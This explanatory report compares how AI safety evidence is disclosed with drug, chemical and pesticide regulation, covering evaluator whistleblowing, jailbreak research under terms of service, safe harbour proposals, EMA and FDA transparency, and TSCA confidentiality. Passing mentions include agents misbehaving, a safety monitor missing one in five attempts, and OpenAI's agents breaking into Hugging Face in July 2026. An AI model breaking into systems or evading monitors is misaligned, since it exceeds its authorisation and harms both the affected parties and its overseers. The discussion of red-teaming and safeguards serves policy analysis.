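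Korbak's case depends mainly on what OpenAI had authorised. A company that appoints someone to answer an evaluator's questions has consented to some disclosures, and only its policies and instructions determine which ones. Korbak would have had statutory protection for taking the same facts to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to think that they revealed a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Balesni's conversations with his managers could also qualify for protection if he warned them of such a risk, but he would need to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. Opening an email is not a disclosure, so these laws would not help Wang with that accusation.

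This is an odd result, since private evaluators do much of the checking, and LawAI says that the Attorney General still needs access to specialists who can assess such reports. An official who received the engineer's monitoring logs might well have to ask an organisation like METR what they meant. But a law that let employees give any evaluator anything would reasonably worry developers, because evaluators also work with their competitors. A narrower rule could protect employees' honest answers to an evaluator their employer has engaged, as long as the answers concern that engagement. The secrets would then stay with people already bound by an NDA. Developers and evaluators could write that rule into their contracts now.

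The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check. Embedded evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff, and an engineer who has seen METR's contact lose his job may answer the questions evaluators ask without volunteering more.

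### Testing without an invitation

Research may break a developer's terms of service even if it takes no trade secret. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that leading developers' terms prohibit much safety research. For example, researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get past the model's refusals) to find out whether it threatens national security. Researchers have to jailbreak a model to test whether its safeguards withstand a determined attacker.

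The usual penalty is an account ban, which the developer can impose at almost no expense and without going to court. A ban can end a study halfway through, and it prevents the researcher from repeating the test on the next version of the model. An automated system may impose the ban without anyone intending to suppress criticism, since a good test of the safeguards looks like an attack on them.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who breaks the terms from an ordinary account is therefore probably safe from this charge. A researcher who opens a new account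 under another name after a ban is in a weaker position, because the developer has withdrawn its permission.

Copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. It is doubtful that a cleverly worded prompt bypasses such a measure. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research on generative AI, after the Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from this rule. That conclusion was somewhat reassuring about copyright, but companies' bans remained in place.

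### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the paper behind the Stanford brief, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it protects these researchers from account bans, for instance by letting a university or another trusted body vet them, or by offering a fair appeal.

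The proposed safe harbour for AI research follows the example of computer security, where companies commonly promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly, and where the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Those protections may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because it may not count as security research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven developers it had reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

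Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal, mostly through bounties. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but required participants to sign an NDA covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. This gives previously uninvited researchers permission and money, and helps OpenAI fix its filters, but the researchers can't publish their findings. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, released a standard safe harbour for AI research, though it applies only to companies that adopt it. No major developer appears to have accepted the whole proposal.

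Critics object that a safe harbour would also protect attackers, who can call themselves researchers and send the same prompts. This is a weak objection to the legal commitment, because the developer would promise only not to sue people acting in good faith and could still sue anyone else. The terms of service are also unlikely to deter somebody planning a biological attack.

The objection is much stronger against protection from bans. Closing an account interrupts an attack in progress, and a protected account would give an impostor more attempts. Competitors might also use protected accounts to copy a model's abilities. Even an honest researcher who succeeds may end up with instructions for a weapon on a laptop. Vetting would reduce these risks but would exclude capable amateurs, and if the developer did the vetting, it could turn away its critics. A reasonable compromise would protect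 most research after light checks and require vetting by an outside body for tests involving weapons or very large numbers of queries.

### What each group can find out

Employees are best placed to discover what a company does when nobody is assessing it. The engineer on duty knows if the monitor was off for a week in June. Employees also know which documents exist, so they notice what an evaluator hasn't requested. But most of them see only their own team's work, some hold shares whose value depends on good news, and they can rarely publish what they know. An invited evaluator can compare records from the whole company, and METR can compare several companies and publish a conclusion under its own name.

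Uninvited researchers can test the product that customers actually use, including after an update that no evaluator has examined. They choose their own questions, need nobody's approval to publish, and don't depend on the developer for future invitations. Other people can repeat their tests, so their work is the closest thing to public verification of a closed model. If a developer has released a model's weights, uninvited researchers can also study its internal activity, which many invited evaluators of closed models cannot do. But they can learn almost nothing about unreleased models, training records or how often a company's own agents misbehave.

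The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would have been hard to find. It affected contractors' chats, so a researcher testing an ordinary account could have found the filters working. An invited evaluator would have had to think to ask about contractors. A contractor might have noticed the model answering questions it should have refused, but California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

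## Medicines: regulators see the data, and the public sees part of it

AI developers mostly decide for themselves who sees their safety evidence, but a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show its evidence to a regulator, which can keep the drug off the market until it is satisfied. How much of that evidence the public should see is a separate question, and the answer has changed a good deal since about 2010. Researchers have also compared the regulators' confidential files with what companies told the public.

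### What the regulator gets and what everyone else gets

A company applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) submits data on individual patients as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians can rerun the company's calculations, try other methods and check whether the company kept to its original plan. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on clinical study reports, in which the company describes a trial's design, methods and results in detail. The agency began piloting its own analysis of patient data in 2022. In both places the public relies on delegated verification by an official body, which can check a company's claims without the company's invitation.

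| Evidence | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data on each patient | The FDA gets it; the public does not | The EMA can ask for it; the public does not get it |
| Full clinical study reports | The FDA gets them but does not routinely publish them | The EMA publishes them for many new medicines, with redactions |
| Summary results of trials | Sponsors must post them, usually within a year | Sponsors must post them, usually within a year |
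| Reasons for approving a drug | The FDA publishes its reviews | The EMA publishes its assessment |
| Reasons for refusing a drug | The FDA has published many letters since 2025, with interruptions | The EMA publishes them after each decision |

The FDA has long kept nearly everything about an unapproved drug confidential, sometimes even the fact that a company has applied. US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. After approving a drug, the agency publishes its reviewers' assessments, which contain much of the reasoning behind the decision but not the underlying study reports.

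The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though they can delay this if the FDA has not yet approved the product. Registration is useful even when the results never appear, because anyone can see that a trial started and that its results are missing.

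Many trial results go unreported. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* cites evidence that sponsors miss the reporting deadline for about 60% of the trials the law covers, and that fewer than half of industry-sponsored trials comply fully. Universities also run many trials, but *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites an earlier survey in which only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

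### The fight over Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a flu drug made by Roche, partly because they believed it prevented pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. Much of the evidence for that belief came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in full in journals.

In 2009 a team from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, was updating its review of flu drugs. A Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the review's conclusion about complications depended on the 2003 article. The team asked for the article's data and was referred to Roche, which wanted a confidentiality agreement that the team would not sign. Under pressure from the medical journal *The BMJ*, Roche promised the full study reports but at first supplied only parts of them, and the team got more from the EMA in 2011. Roche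 handed over the full reports in 2013, and GlaxoSmithKline did the same for its similar drug, zanamivir.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 107 study reports and analysed 20 trials of oseltamivir, with 9,623 participants, and 26 trials of zanamivir, with 14,628. In adults, oseltamivir cut the time until symptoms first eased by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions (estimated difference 0.15 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.78 to 0.91).

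The pneumonia results depended on how the trials recorded the disease. Where patients reported it themselves without verification, oseltamivir reduced cases by one percentage point, so doctors would have to treat 100 people to prevent one case. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant, and no oseltamivir treatment trial reported on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. The drug also caused one extra adult to vomit for every 22 treated. Among people taking it to avoid flu, symptomatic flu fell by about three percentage points, while psychiatric problems rose by about one.

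Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the treatment trials could not settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia, because none of them had defined pneumonia or the other complications. A reader of the 2003 article had little chance of discovering this. The FDA, which had the data, was more cautious than many of the health authorities that recommended the drug, and the American label said that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Governments, including that of the United States, stockpiled the drug anyway.

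Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points out that there were no randomised trials of severe outcomes to pool, but that observational studies consistently suggested the drug reduced deaths among severely ill patients. It recommends treating hospitalised patients with the drug and keeping the stockpiles. Observational studies are weaker evidence, because patients who received the drug may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. The published reports let people who did not trust Roche or the Cochrane team examine the evidence themselves. They did not end the argument, and disclosure in general should not be expected to do so.

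### How Europe decides what is confidential

The EMA went further than the FDA. In October 2016, under its Policy 0070, it began publishing companies' clinical reports without waiting for requests. According to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*, the agency publishes clinical overviews, study reports, protocols and descriptions of the statistical methods. Under the policy, the EMA also intends to release data on individual patients, but it is unlikely to start soon.

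Companies can ask the EMA to withhold confidential business information (CBI) from publication. *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by an EMA official, describes the procedure. While the agency is assessing the drug, it invites the company to prepare a public version of its reports. The company marks the passages it wants to remove and fills in a table for each document, explaining precisely how publication would undermine its economic interests. It must submit all this within 30 days of the EMA scientific committee's opinion. The agency then has up to 84 days to review the requests, and the deadline for publication is 120 days after the opinion.

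The EMA refuses a redaction request if the justification is too vague or the information is already public, for example in the drug's official product description. It also won't accept the removal of entire paragraphs or pages, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data*.

In the policy's first year, the EMA published 3,279 documents from 54 applications, totalling 1,308,244 pages. Henry-Eude's *EMA update on Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* shows that companies asked for commercial redactions in 145 of the documents and that the EMA accepted some in 48. Bristows' *The EMA's clinical data publication policy* puts the redacted share at 0.01% of pages. The share was the same for the Covid-19 medicines of 2022, when companies proposed commercial redactions in 7 of 46 procedures and the EMA accepted some in 3.

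That 0.01% figure has limits. The policy covers clinical reports but not the detailed manufacturing files, where a drug company keeps many of its most valuable secrets. The figure also excludes redactions that protect patients' privacy. And in 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, the EMA suspended publication for new medicines and, except for Covid-19 products, did not resume until September 2023. The figure does show that companies asked for about three times as many redacted documents as they could justify to somebody who checked.

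EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, proposed in its submission on the policy that the EMA could instead review commercial redactions only when somebody requested the document. That would save the agency a lot of work, but an unjustified redaction would stand until a reader suspected it and asked.

Regulation 536/2014, the EU's law on clinical trials, also presumes openness. Article 81(4) makes the EU's trial database public unless confidentiality is justified on grounds such as protecting personal data or CBI. Even CBI must be disclosed if there is an overriding public interest. Sponsors upload two versions of each document, a complete one for the authorities and a public one without the confidential parts.

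Companies challenged the EMA's approach in court. PTC Therapeutics had a conditional licence for a drug to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. When another drug company requested PTC's clinical study report, the EMA decided to release it with some redactions. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, largely agreed that such reports should be presumed confidential.

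In January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed PTC's appeal and a similar one over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. FDAnews' *EU Court of Justice Confirms Access to Data in Marketing Authorization Applications* (2020) reports that the court rejected a general presumption of confidentiality. According to the EMA, the judges also confirmed that exceptions to transparency must be narrow and found that the companies had not established a risk of concrete harm. A company can therefore still protect a particular passage, but it has to explain what harm disclosing it would do.

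### What companies said about their rejections

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades it kept these letters confidential, and the public had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

The FDA's own researchers could read both the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs and the companies' press releases about them. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into separate statements and looked for each statement in the company's press release. Companies had repeated only 93 of 687 statements, or 14%. They issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter.

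This count gives trivial and serious complaints equal weight, so a company could score badly even if it honestly reported the main problem. Other results in the study are harder to excuse. For 13 of the 32 letters that asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy, the company issued no press release mentioning the request. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and companies disclosed this in a press release for only one of them.

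Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA declines to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) reports that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the FDA's reasons for refusal.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency and also decided against publishing them, wrote, "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources." Redacting the letters would have taken too many people.

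In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, with trade secrets and other confidential commercial information removed. It justified this partly by citing the 2015 study, in which companies had left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. All the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that the vast majority were already on its website. But that September the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, which *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports had never been public before.

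The policy has been unstable since then. In *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader, 2026), Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, writes that the FDA stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it for an unnamed drug company. The firm wanted the agency to warn companies before publication so that they could contest the redactions. The FDA confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause, but by 2 December the agency had posted two letters it had sent that same month.

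One of them went to Capricor, which makes a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports both the company's account and the FDA's. Capricor said that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies" and not enough evidence that the treatment worked. The FDA, in its own statement, accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations". It said that the main trial had broken the rules on blinding, which stop participants and researchers from knowing who gets the real treatment, and that the analysis plan had been changed after the fact. An investor or a patient's parent could draw quite different conclusions from the two accounts.

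Publication also affects what companies write. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises them to draft their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the letter.

### Does disclosure help competitors?

A drug company spends heavily on trials, so a rival that could use the results for free would have an unfair advantage. In the PTC case, a competitor had asked for the report.

The main legal protection is data exclusivity, a period in which the regulator will not let another company rely on the original company's trials. Makers of generic drugs normally rely on them because repeating the trials would be expensive and hard to defend ethically. In the United States the period is generally five years for a new chemical drug and 12 for a biological one. Under the EU's long-standing rule, a generic company has to wait eight years before it can apply and ten before it can sell.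 This protection does not depend on secrecy, so even if a study report is published in full, a rival still cannot use it to get a licence while the period lasts.

The protection has gaps. A company might use a published report to win approval in a country without similar rules, although the EMA's terms of use forbid this. Data exclusivity also doesn't stop a rival with a different drug for the same disease from learning which doses failed or which outcomes the regulator cares about. Some of that learning is good for patients, because it can keep a second company from repeating a failed trial on new volunteers, but the rival is learning from trials the first company paid for.

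Rejection letters are the hardest case, because data exclusivity starts only when the regulator approves the drug. If the FDA publishes a rejection letter, competitors learn what went wrong and the company gets no exclusivity in return. RAPS's *Expert*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, also reports the lawyer Eva Temkin's argument that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations. The EMA does publish its refusals, however. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter, it issues a short explanation on the Friday after the committee meets and the full documents after the final decision.

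### Controlled access

Patient data is hard to redact, because removing every detail that might identify somebody can make the data useless. Archives such as the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project and Vivli, a non-profit platform, let researchers use the data under restrictions. A researcher submits a plan with the question they want to answer. Reviewers check that the question is scientific and the researcher competent, and the researcher signs an agreement not to identify patients or pass on the data. Researchers usually analyse the data on a secure server, from which they can export results but not patient records.

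YODA's first project examined a bone-growth protein for spinal surgery made by Medtronic, a device company. Critics had accused researchers paid by Medtronic of exaggerating the protein's benefits and playing down its harms. Medtronic gave YODA its full trial data, and YODA commissioned two separate teams to analyse it. In 2013 both reported that the protein had little or no clear advantage over an ordinary bone graft and might slightly raise the risk of cancer, though the evidence on cancer was uncertain. The public could not see the patient data, but it had two analyses to rely on instead of one.

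Researchers who use the archives can publish unfavourable results without the company's permission, which some AI evaluators could not do in 2026. But the archives mostly depend on companies volunteering their trials, and some companies keep some control over who gets access. Researchers who have to name a question in advance also cannot browse the data for problems.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

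Drug companies and AI developers have similar reasons to tell the public less than they know. The press releases that Lurie and colleagues studied left out most of the FDA's objections, and Anthropic's public statement in August about its research speed-up left out the company's own doubts. AI developers can also reword a threshold after seeing how close they are to it, which parallels Capricor's case.

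Trial registration would be fairly easy to copy for AI assessments. If developers and evaluators publicly registered each outside assessment when it began, with the question and the planned method, readers would notice if a report never appeared. This would expose assessments that were abandoned or quietly blocked, without revealing confidential evidence. The American experience with trial registration suggests that somebody would also have to enforce the requirement.

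The EMA's practice of publishing full reports would be harder to apply to AI, because drug trials have more settled methods. Reviewers broadly agree on how to randomise patients, choose a main outcome in advance and test the difference between two groups, so an expert who gets the full report knows what to look for. Nobody has an equally accepted way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's answer depended heavily on its choices of method. More disclosure would help outsiders argue about those choices, but would not give them a standard for deciding who was right. This is a difference of degree, since drug trials can also have gaps in their methods, as when the Tamiflu trials left pneumonia undefined.

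A medicine is also a fixed product. The tablet in the pharmacy has the same contents as the tablet in the trial, and the manufacturer generally needs permission to make an important change. An AI developer can change a model's training, instructions or filters from one week to the next, so an approval based on last spring's evidence might be a poor guide to the system in use today.

A drug company can publish its safety evidence while keeping its manufacturing methods secret, which helps explain why the EMA needs so few commercial redactions. But for some AI claims, such as Anthropic's about the speed of its research, the evidence would reveal the methods. Data exclusivity could not solve this, because it works by denying rivals regulatory approval, and an AI company doesn't need approval to use a better training method it learns from a published report.

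Drug regulators get most of their power from licensing. A drug company that refuses to show the FDA its data cannot sell the drug in the United States. Anthropic, by contrast, could go on selling its models in Britain after it refused to show a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment of its research.

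## Chemicals, pesticides and tobacco: justified claims and the constitutional limit

Chemical companies, like drug companies, have to give US regulators information they would rather keep from competitors. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals, lets them ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep it confidential. In June 2016 Congress rewrote section 14 of the Act, which governs these requests, so that companies have to justify many of them. The new procedure is a ready-made model for testing an AI developer's secrecy claims. The US Constitution limits laws that go further and make genuine trade secrets public, and the main cases on that limit concern pesticides and tobacco.

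### How a company claims secrecy for a chemical

A company must claim confidentiality when it submits the information. Under section 14, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis for thinking that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position and that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. It usually has to substantiate the claim, and one of its officials must certify that all of this is true. To keep a chemical's exact identity confidential, the company must supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable.

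Companies don't have to substantiate confidentiality claims for some information, including manufacturing processes, customers' names, production volumes and the full composition of a mixture. Congress presumably thought that these were nearly always real secrets.

EPA then has 90 days to approve or deny the claim. It must review every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already on the market, and a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need substantiation. If it denies a claim, it must give written reasons and wait 30 days before disclosing the information, during which the company can sue to stop it. If EPA misses its deadline, the information stays secret.

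Protection for information that needs substantiation lasts ten years. A company can request any number of ten-year extensions, but EPA must review each request. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company that does not ask in time loses protection without further notice, but the information stays secret if EPA is late. For anything except a chemical's identity, the company may resubmit the reasons it gave ten years earlier. This is an odd concession, since expiry is meant to test whether the old reasons still hold.

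Health and safety studies get less protection. EPA can disclose studies of any chemical on sale, and of unsold chemicals for which the law requires testing or advance notice. It can't use this power to reveal manufacturing processes or the proportions of a mixture. Before the reform, an article in Chemical Regulation Reporter argued that Congress had meant to protect secret chemical identities even in health and safety studies, while giving the public what it needs to evaluate them. A reader can judge how well a company ran a study without knowing the chemical's name, but a factory worker who reads that an unnamed chemical damages the liver can't tell whether that chemical is present in the factory.

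EPA must disclose confidential information if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk, and it may not weigh the cost to the company. State governments can obtain confidential information to enforce their own laws if they agree to protect it. In an emergency, a doctor, nurse, poison-control worker or firefighter can get the information immediately and sign a confidentiality agreement afterwards. A doctor asking outside an emergency has to sign first. In both cases, the doctor may tell a patient whatever is needed for treatment. Other people who obtain secrets under section 14 and knowingly leak them can be imprisoned for up to a year.

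Congressional committees can get all of this information from EPA by asking in writing. EPA could not refuse such a request for the reasons Anthropic gave the House of Commons committee.

### What the reviews have found

Before 2016, companies could claim secrecy for most information without giving reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of their notices for new chemicals. EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year because challenges took so much work, and companies withdrew nearly all of those claims. The withdrawals suggest that companies made claims they did not expect to defend, but they don't show how common overclaiming was, because EPA chose claims that looked doubtful. An EPA study from 1992 had already found extensive problems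 with inappropriate claims.

At first, EPA's decisions seemed to have changed little after the reform. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* shows that EPA had approved 523 of its first 572 decided cases in full. Soon afterwards, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, complained that EPA had approved 97.8% of claims at least in part and had explained 608 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the submission met the legal requirements.

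Later reviews were much tougher, as three editions of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* show.

| Cases decided so far | Approved in full | Denied in full | Approved in part | Denied at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest count | 523 | 15, including 10 still open to appeal | 34 | 9% |
| January 2021 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 44% |
| October 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 38% |
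| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 39% |

Companies therefore failed to justify some or all of their secrecy in 39% of the cases that EPA decided, even though they knew that somebody might check. The failed claims were not necessarily dishonest. EPA can deny a claim because the company filled in the form badly, and EDF found the agency's early explanations for denials as vague as those for approvals. The later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because in 2021 EPA began to count a submission about several chemicals as several cases.

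EPA has struggled to keep up, and delay favours the company. By subtraction, about 7,500 of the 25,027 cases received by April 2025 still awaited a decision, although the statute allows 90 days. In the previous six months, the total number of cases had risen by about 1,950, while EPA had dealt with about 1,440, most of which turned out to need no decision.

The first ten-year claims began to expire on 22 June 2026. EPA's first list named 294 submissions with claims expiring over about five weeks, a rate that Mondaq's *EPA Releases List of Expiring CBI Claims Under TSCA* calculates would exceed 3,000 a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that claims had started to lapse by mid-year. It is too early to know how many companies will let their claims expire, which would be good evidence of how much the secrets were worth.

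Even confidential disclosure can lead to a lawsuit. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* describes a suit by EDF in which the court ordered EPA to hand over about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices by 23 March 2026. A protective order would have limited who could see them. Arkema, one of the companies, sued to keep its secrets out of the case, arguing that the order was too broad and gave it too little protection. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to suspend the order.

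### Europe's fixed lists and the emergency room

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, relies less on case-by-case argument because it classifies much of the information in advance. Article 118 lists details whose disclosure is presumed to harm a company's commercial interests: the full composition of a mixture, a substance's precise use, the exact tonnage, and the links between a manufacturer and its customers. The European Chemicals Agency can still disclose them if urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

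Article 119, by contrast, requires the agency to publish safety information online, free of charge, including the results of each toxicological study, the substance's hazard classification and guidance on safe use. A company cannot keep this information secret by claiming that publication would cause commercial harm. It can ask the agency to withhold some other items, such as the fuller summaries of studies, but the agency will do so only if it accepts the company's justification.

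A fixed list of results that must always be public is easier to administer than TSCA's procedure and harder to abuse, because a company can't claim secrecy for anything on it. But legislators have to know in advance which information matters. The drafters of REACH could name the relevant tests because toxicologists had been running similar ones for decades, whereas a list of AI safety tests drawn up in 2023 would already look dated.

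The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Hazard Communication Standard lets a manufacturer leave a trade secret ingredient's name off the safety data sheet, as long as the sheet describes the hazards. But if a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that treatment requires the name, the manufacturer must provide it immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement later. When there is no emergency, health professionals, workers and their representatives can request the name in writing if they give a health reason and agree to keep it secret. The rule gives the name to people who need it without giving it to competitors, but it helps only after somebody has realised that there is a problem.

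### An AI test result under the chemicals procedure

Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the powers that EPA has under section 14, and a developer had to file its safety tests. The developer files a report on the faulty monitor from the earlier example, with the miss rate of one in five, a description of how the monitor works, and logs of the attempts it missed. The developer claims that the whole report is confidential.

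The description of the monitor would probably be treated like a description of a manufacturing process, so the developer would not have to substantiate its claim of confidentiality, and the protection would not expire after ten years.

The developer would find it much harder to justify keeping the miss rate secret. It would have to explain how disclosure could cause substantial competitive harm, which US courts have generally taken to mean harm from a rival's use of the information, not from bad publicity. A rival couldn't build a better monitor just from knowing that this one has a miss rate of 20%. The test also resembles a health and safety study, so if the model were on sale, the regulator could publish the rate anyway. For a model used only internally, the regulator could do so only if the law also required tests or notices for such models.

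The test in Section 14 is commercial harm, so it does not suit the logs, which are sensitive mainly because they could help an attacker. An AI law would need a separate exemption for dangerous information. Without one, developers would have to present security concerns as trade secrets, and the regulator would have to accept those claims knowing that the real concern was security.

The sampling rule is the weakest part of the procedure. If the regulator reviewed only a random quarter of claims, a developer that made 20 unjustified ones would keep about 15 of its secrets. Losing the other five would do it little harm, because the usual consequence of a denied claim is only that the information is disclosed. A developer that knowingly certified something false would risk more, but it can nearly always find an argument for its claim. Under TSCA, anyone can force a review by filing a freedom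 of information request for the document, but they must first know or guess that it exists.

The timetable would also be too slow for AI. The review can take 90 days and the notice another 30, and then the developer can sue. By then the developer may have replaced both the model and the monitor. When protection expires after ten years, the monitor's miss rate would have only historical value. In an AI version, a regulator would need to review every claim that hides a safety result and decide within a few weeks, and protection would need to expire after a year or two.

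The emergency rule would transfer better to AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff were in roughly the same position as a doctor treating a poisoned patient. A rule like TSCA's would entitle such a team to the relevant logs immediately and let it complete the paperwork afterwards.

### Monsanto and the three periods

Under Section 14, the main question is whether a company has a real secret. If it does and the government publishes that secret, the company may have a constitutional claim. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

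The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA registers it, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted for registration. Between 1972 and 1978 the law let companies designate their trade secrets and prohibited EPA from disclosing them. EPA thought this protection covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies sued and persuaded several courts that it could cover safety data too. As a result, EPA could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions. In 1978 Congress changed the law to permit disclosure of nearly all health and safety data. It also let EPA rely on one company's data when considering another company's application, usually in return for payment or after a period of exclusive use.

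Monsanto argued that both changes took its property. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. The answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Is disclosure a taking? |
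|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law was silent; a general criminal law punished officials for unauthorised disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not disclose designated trade secrets | Yes, if the data were designated trade secrets and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

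For the middle period, the government had given an explicit guarantee and could not break it without paying compensation. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit its data in exchange for a valuable registration. The Court held that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

The justices disagreed about the earliest data. The majority thought that a company in an industry of such public concern should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure. Justice O'Connor replied that the criminal law against leaks already applied to officials and carried heavier penalties than the 1972 guarantee. The majority's view is the law, but O'Connor has the better argument about what companies actually expected.

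Hattingh writes that the Court "struck down" part of the statute, while the Department of Justice says in a later brief that the Court "reviewed and sustained" it. The opinion supports the Department's account. A lower court had declared the provisions unconstitutional and forbidden EPA to apply them, and the Supreme Court vacated that judgment. It found "no constitutional infirmity" in the provisions and added in a footnote that nothing in its opinion prevented EPA from using or disclosing the data as the statute allowed. If Monsanto had lost property, it could seek compensation, first through the statute's arbitration procedure where that applied and then from the federal government, but it could not get an injunction to stop the disclosure.

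In another footnote, which may matter more for AI, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If disclosure reveals that a product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the government has not taken a trade secret and owes the company nothing for the lost sales. On this reasoning, a developer would have no claim if customers left because a regulator published the monitor's miss rate, but it might have one if the regulator published the monitor's design and a rival copied it.

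The Court also rejected the lower court's view that disclosure served no purpose once EPA had checked the product. It observed that publishing the data lets outsiders check EPA's decisions and lets people judge risks specific to their own use. This is a good argument for public verification even where a competent regulator has seen everything. Congress had tried to limit the harm to companies by forbidding EPA to give the data to representatives of multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

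### Philip Morris and the recipe for Marlboro

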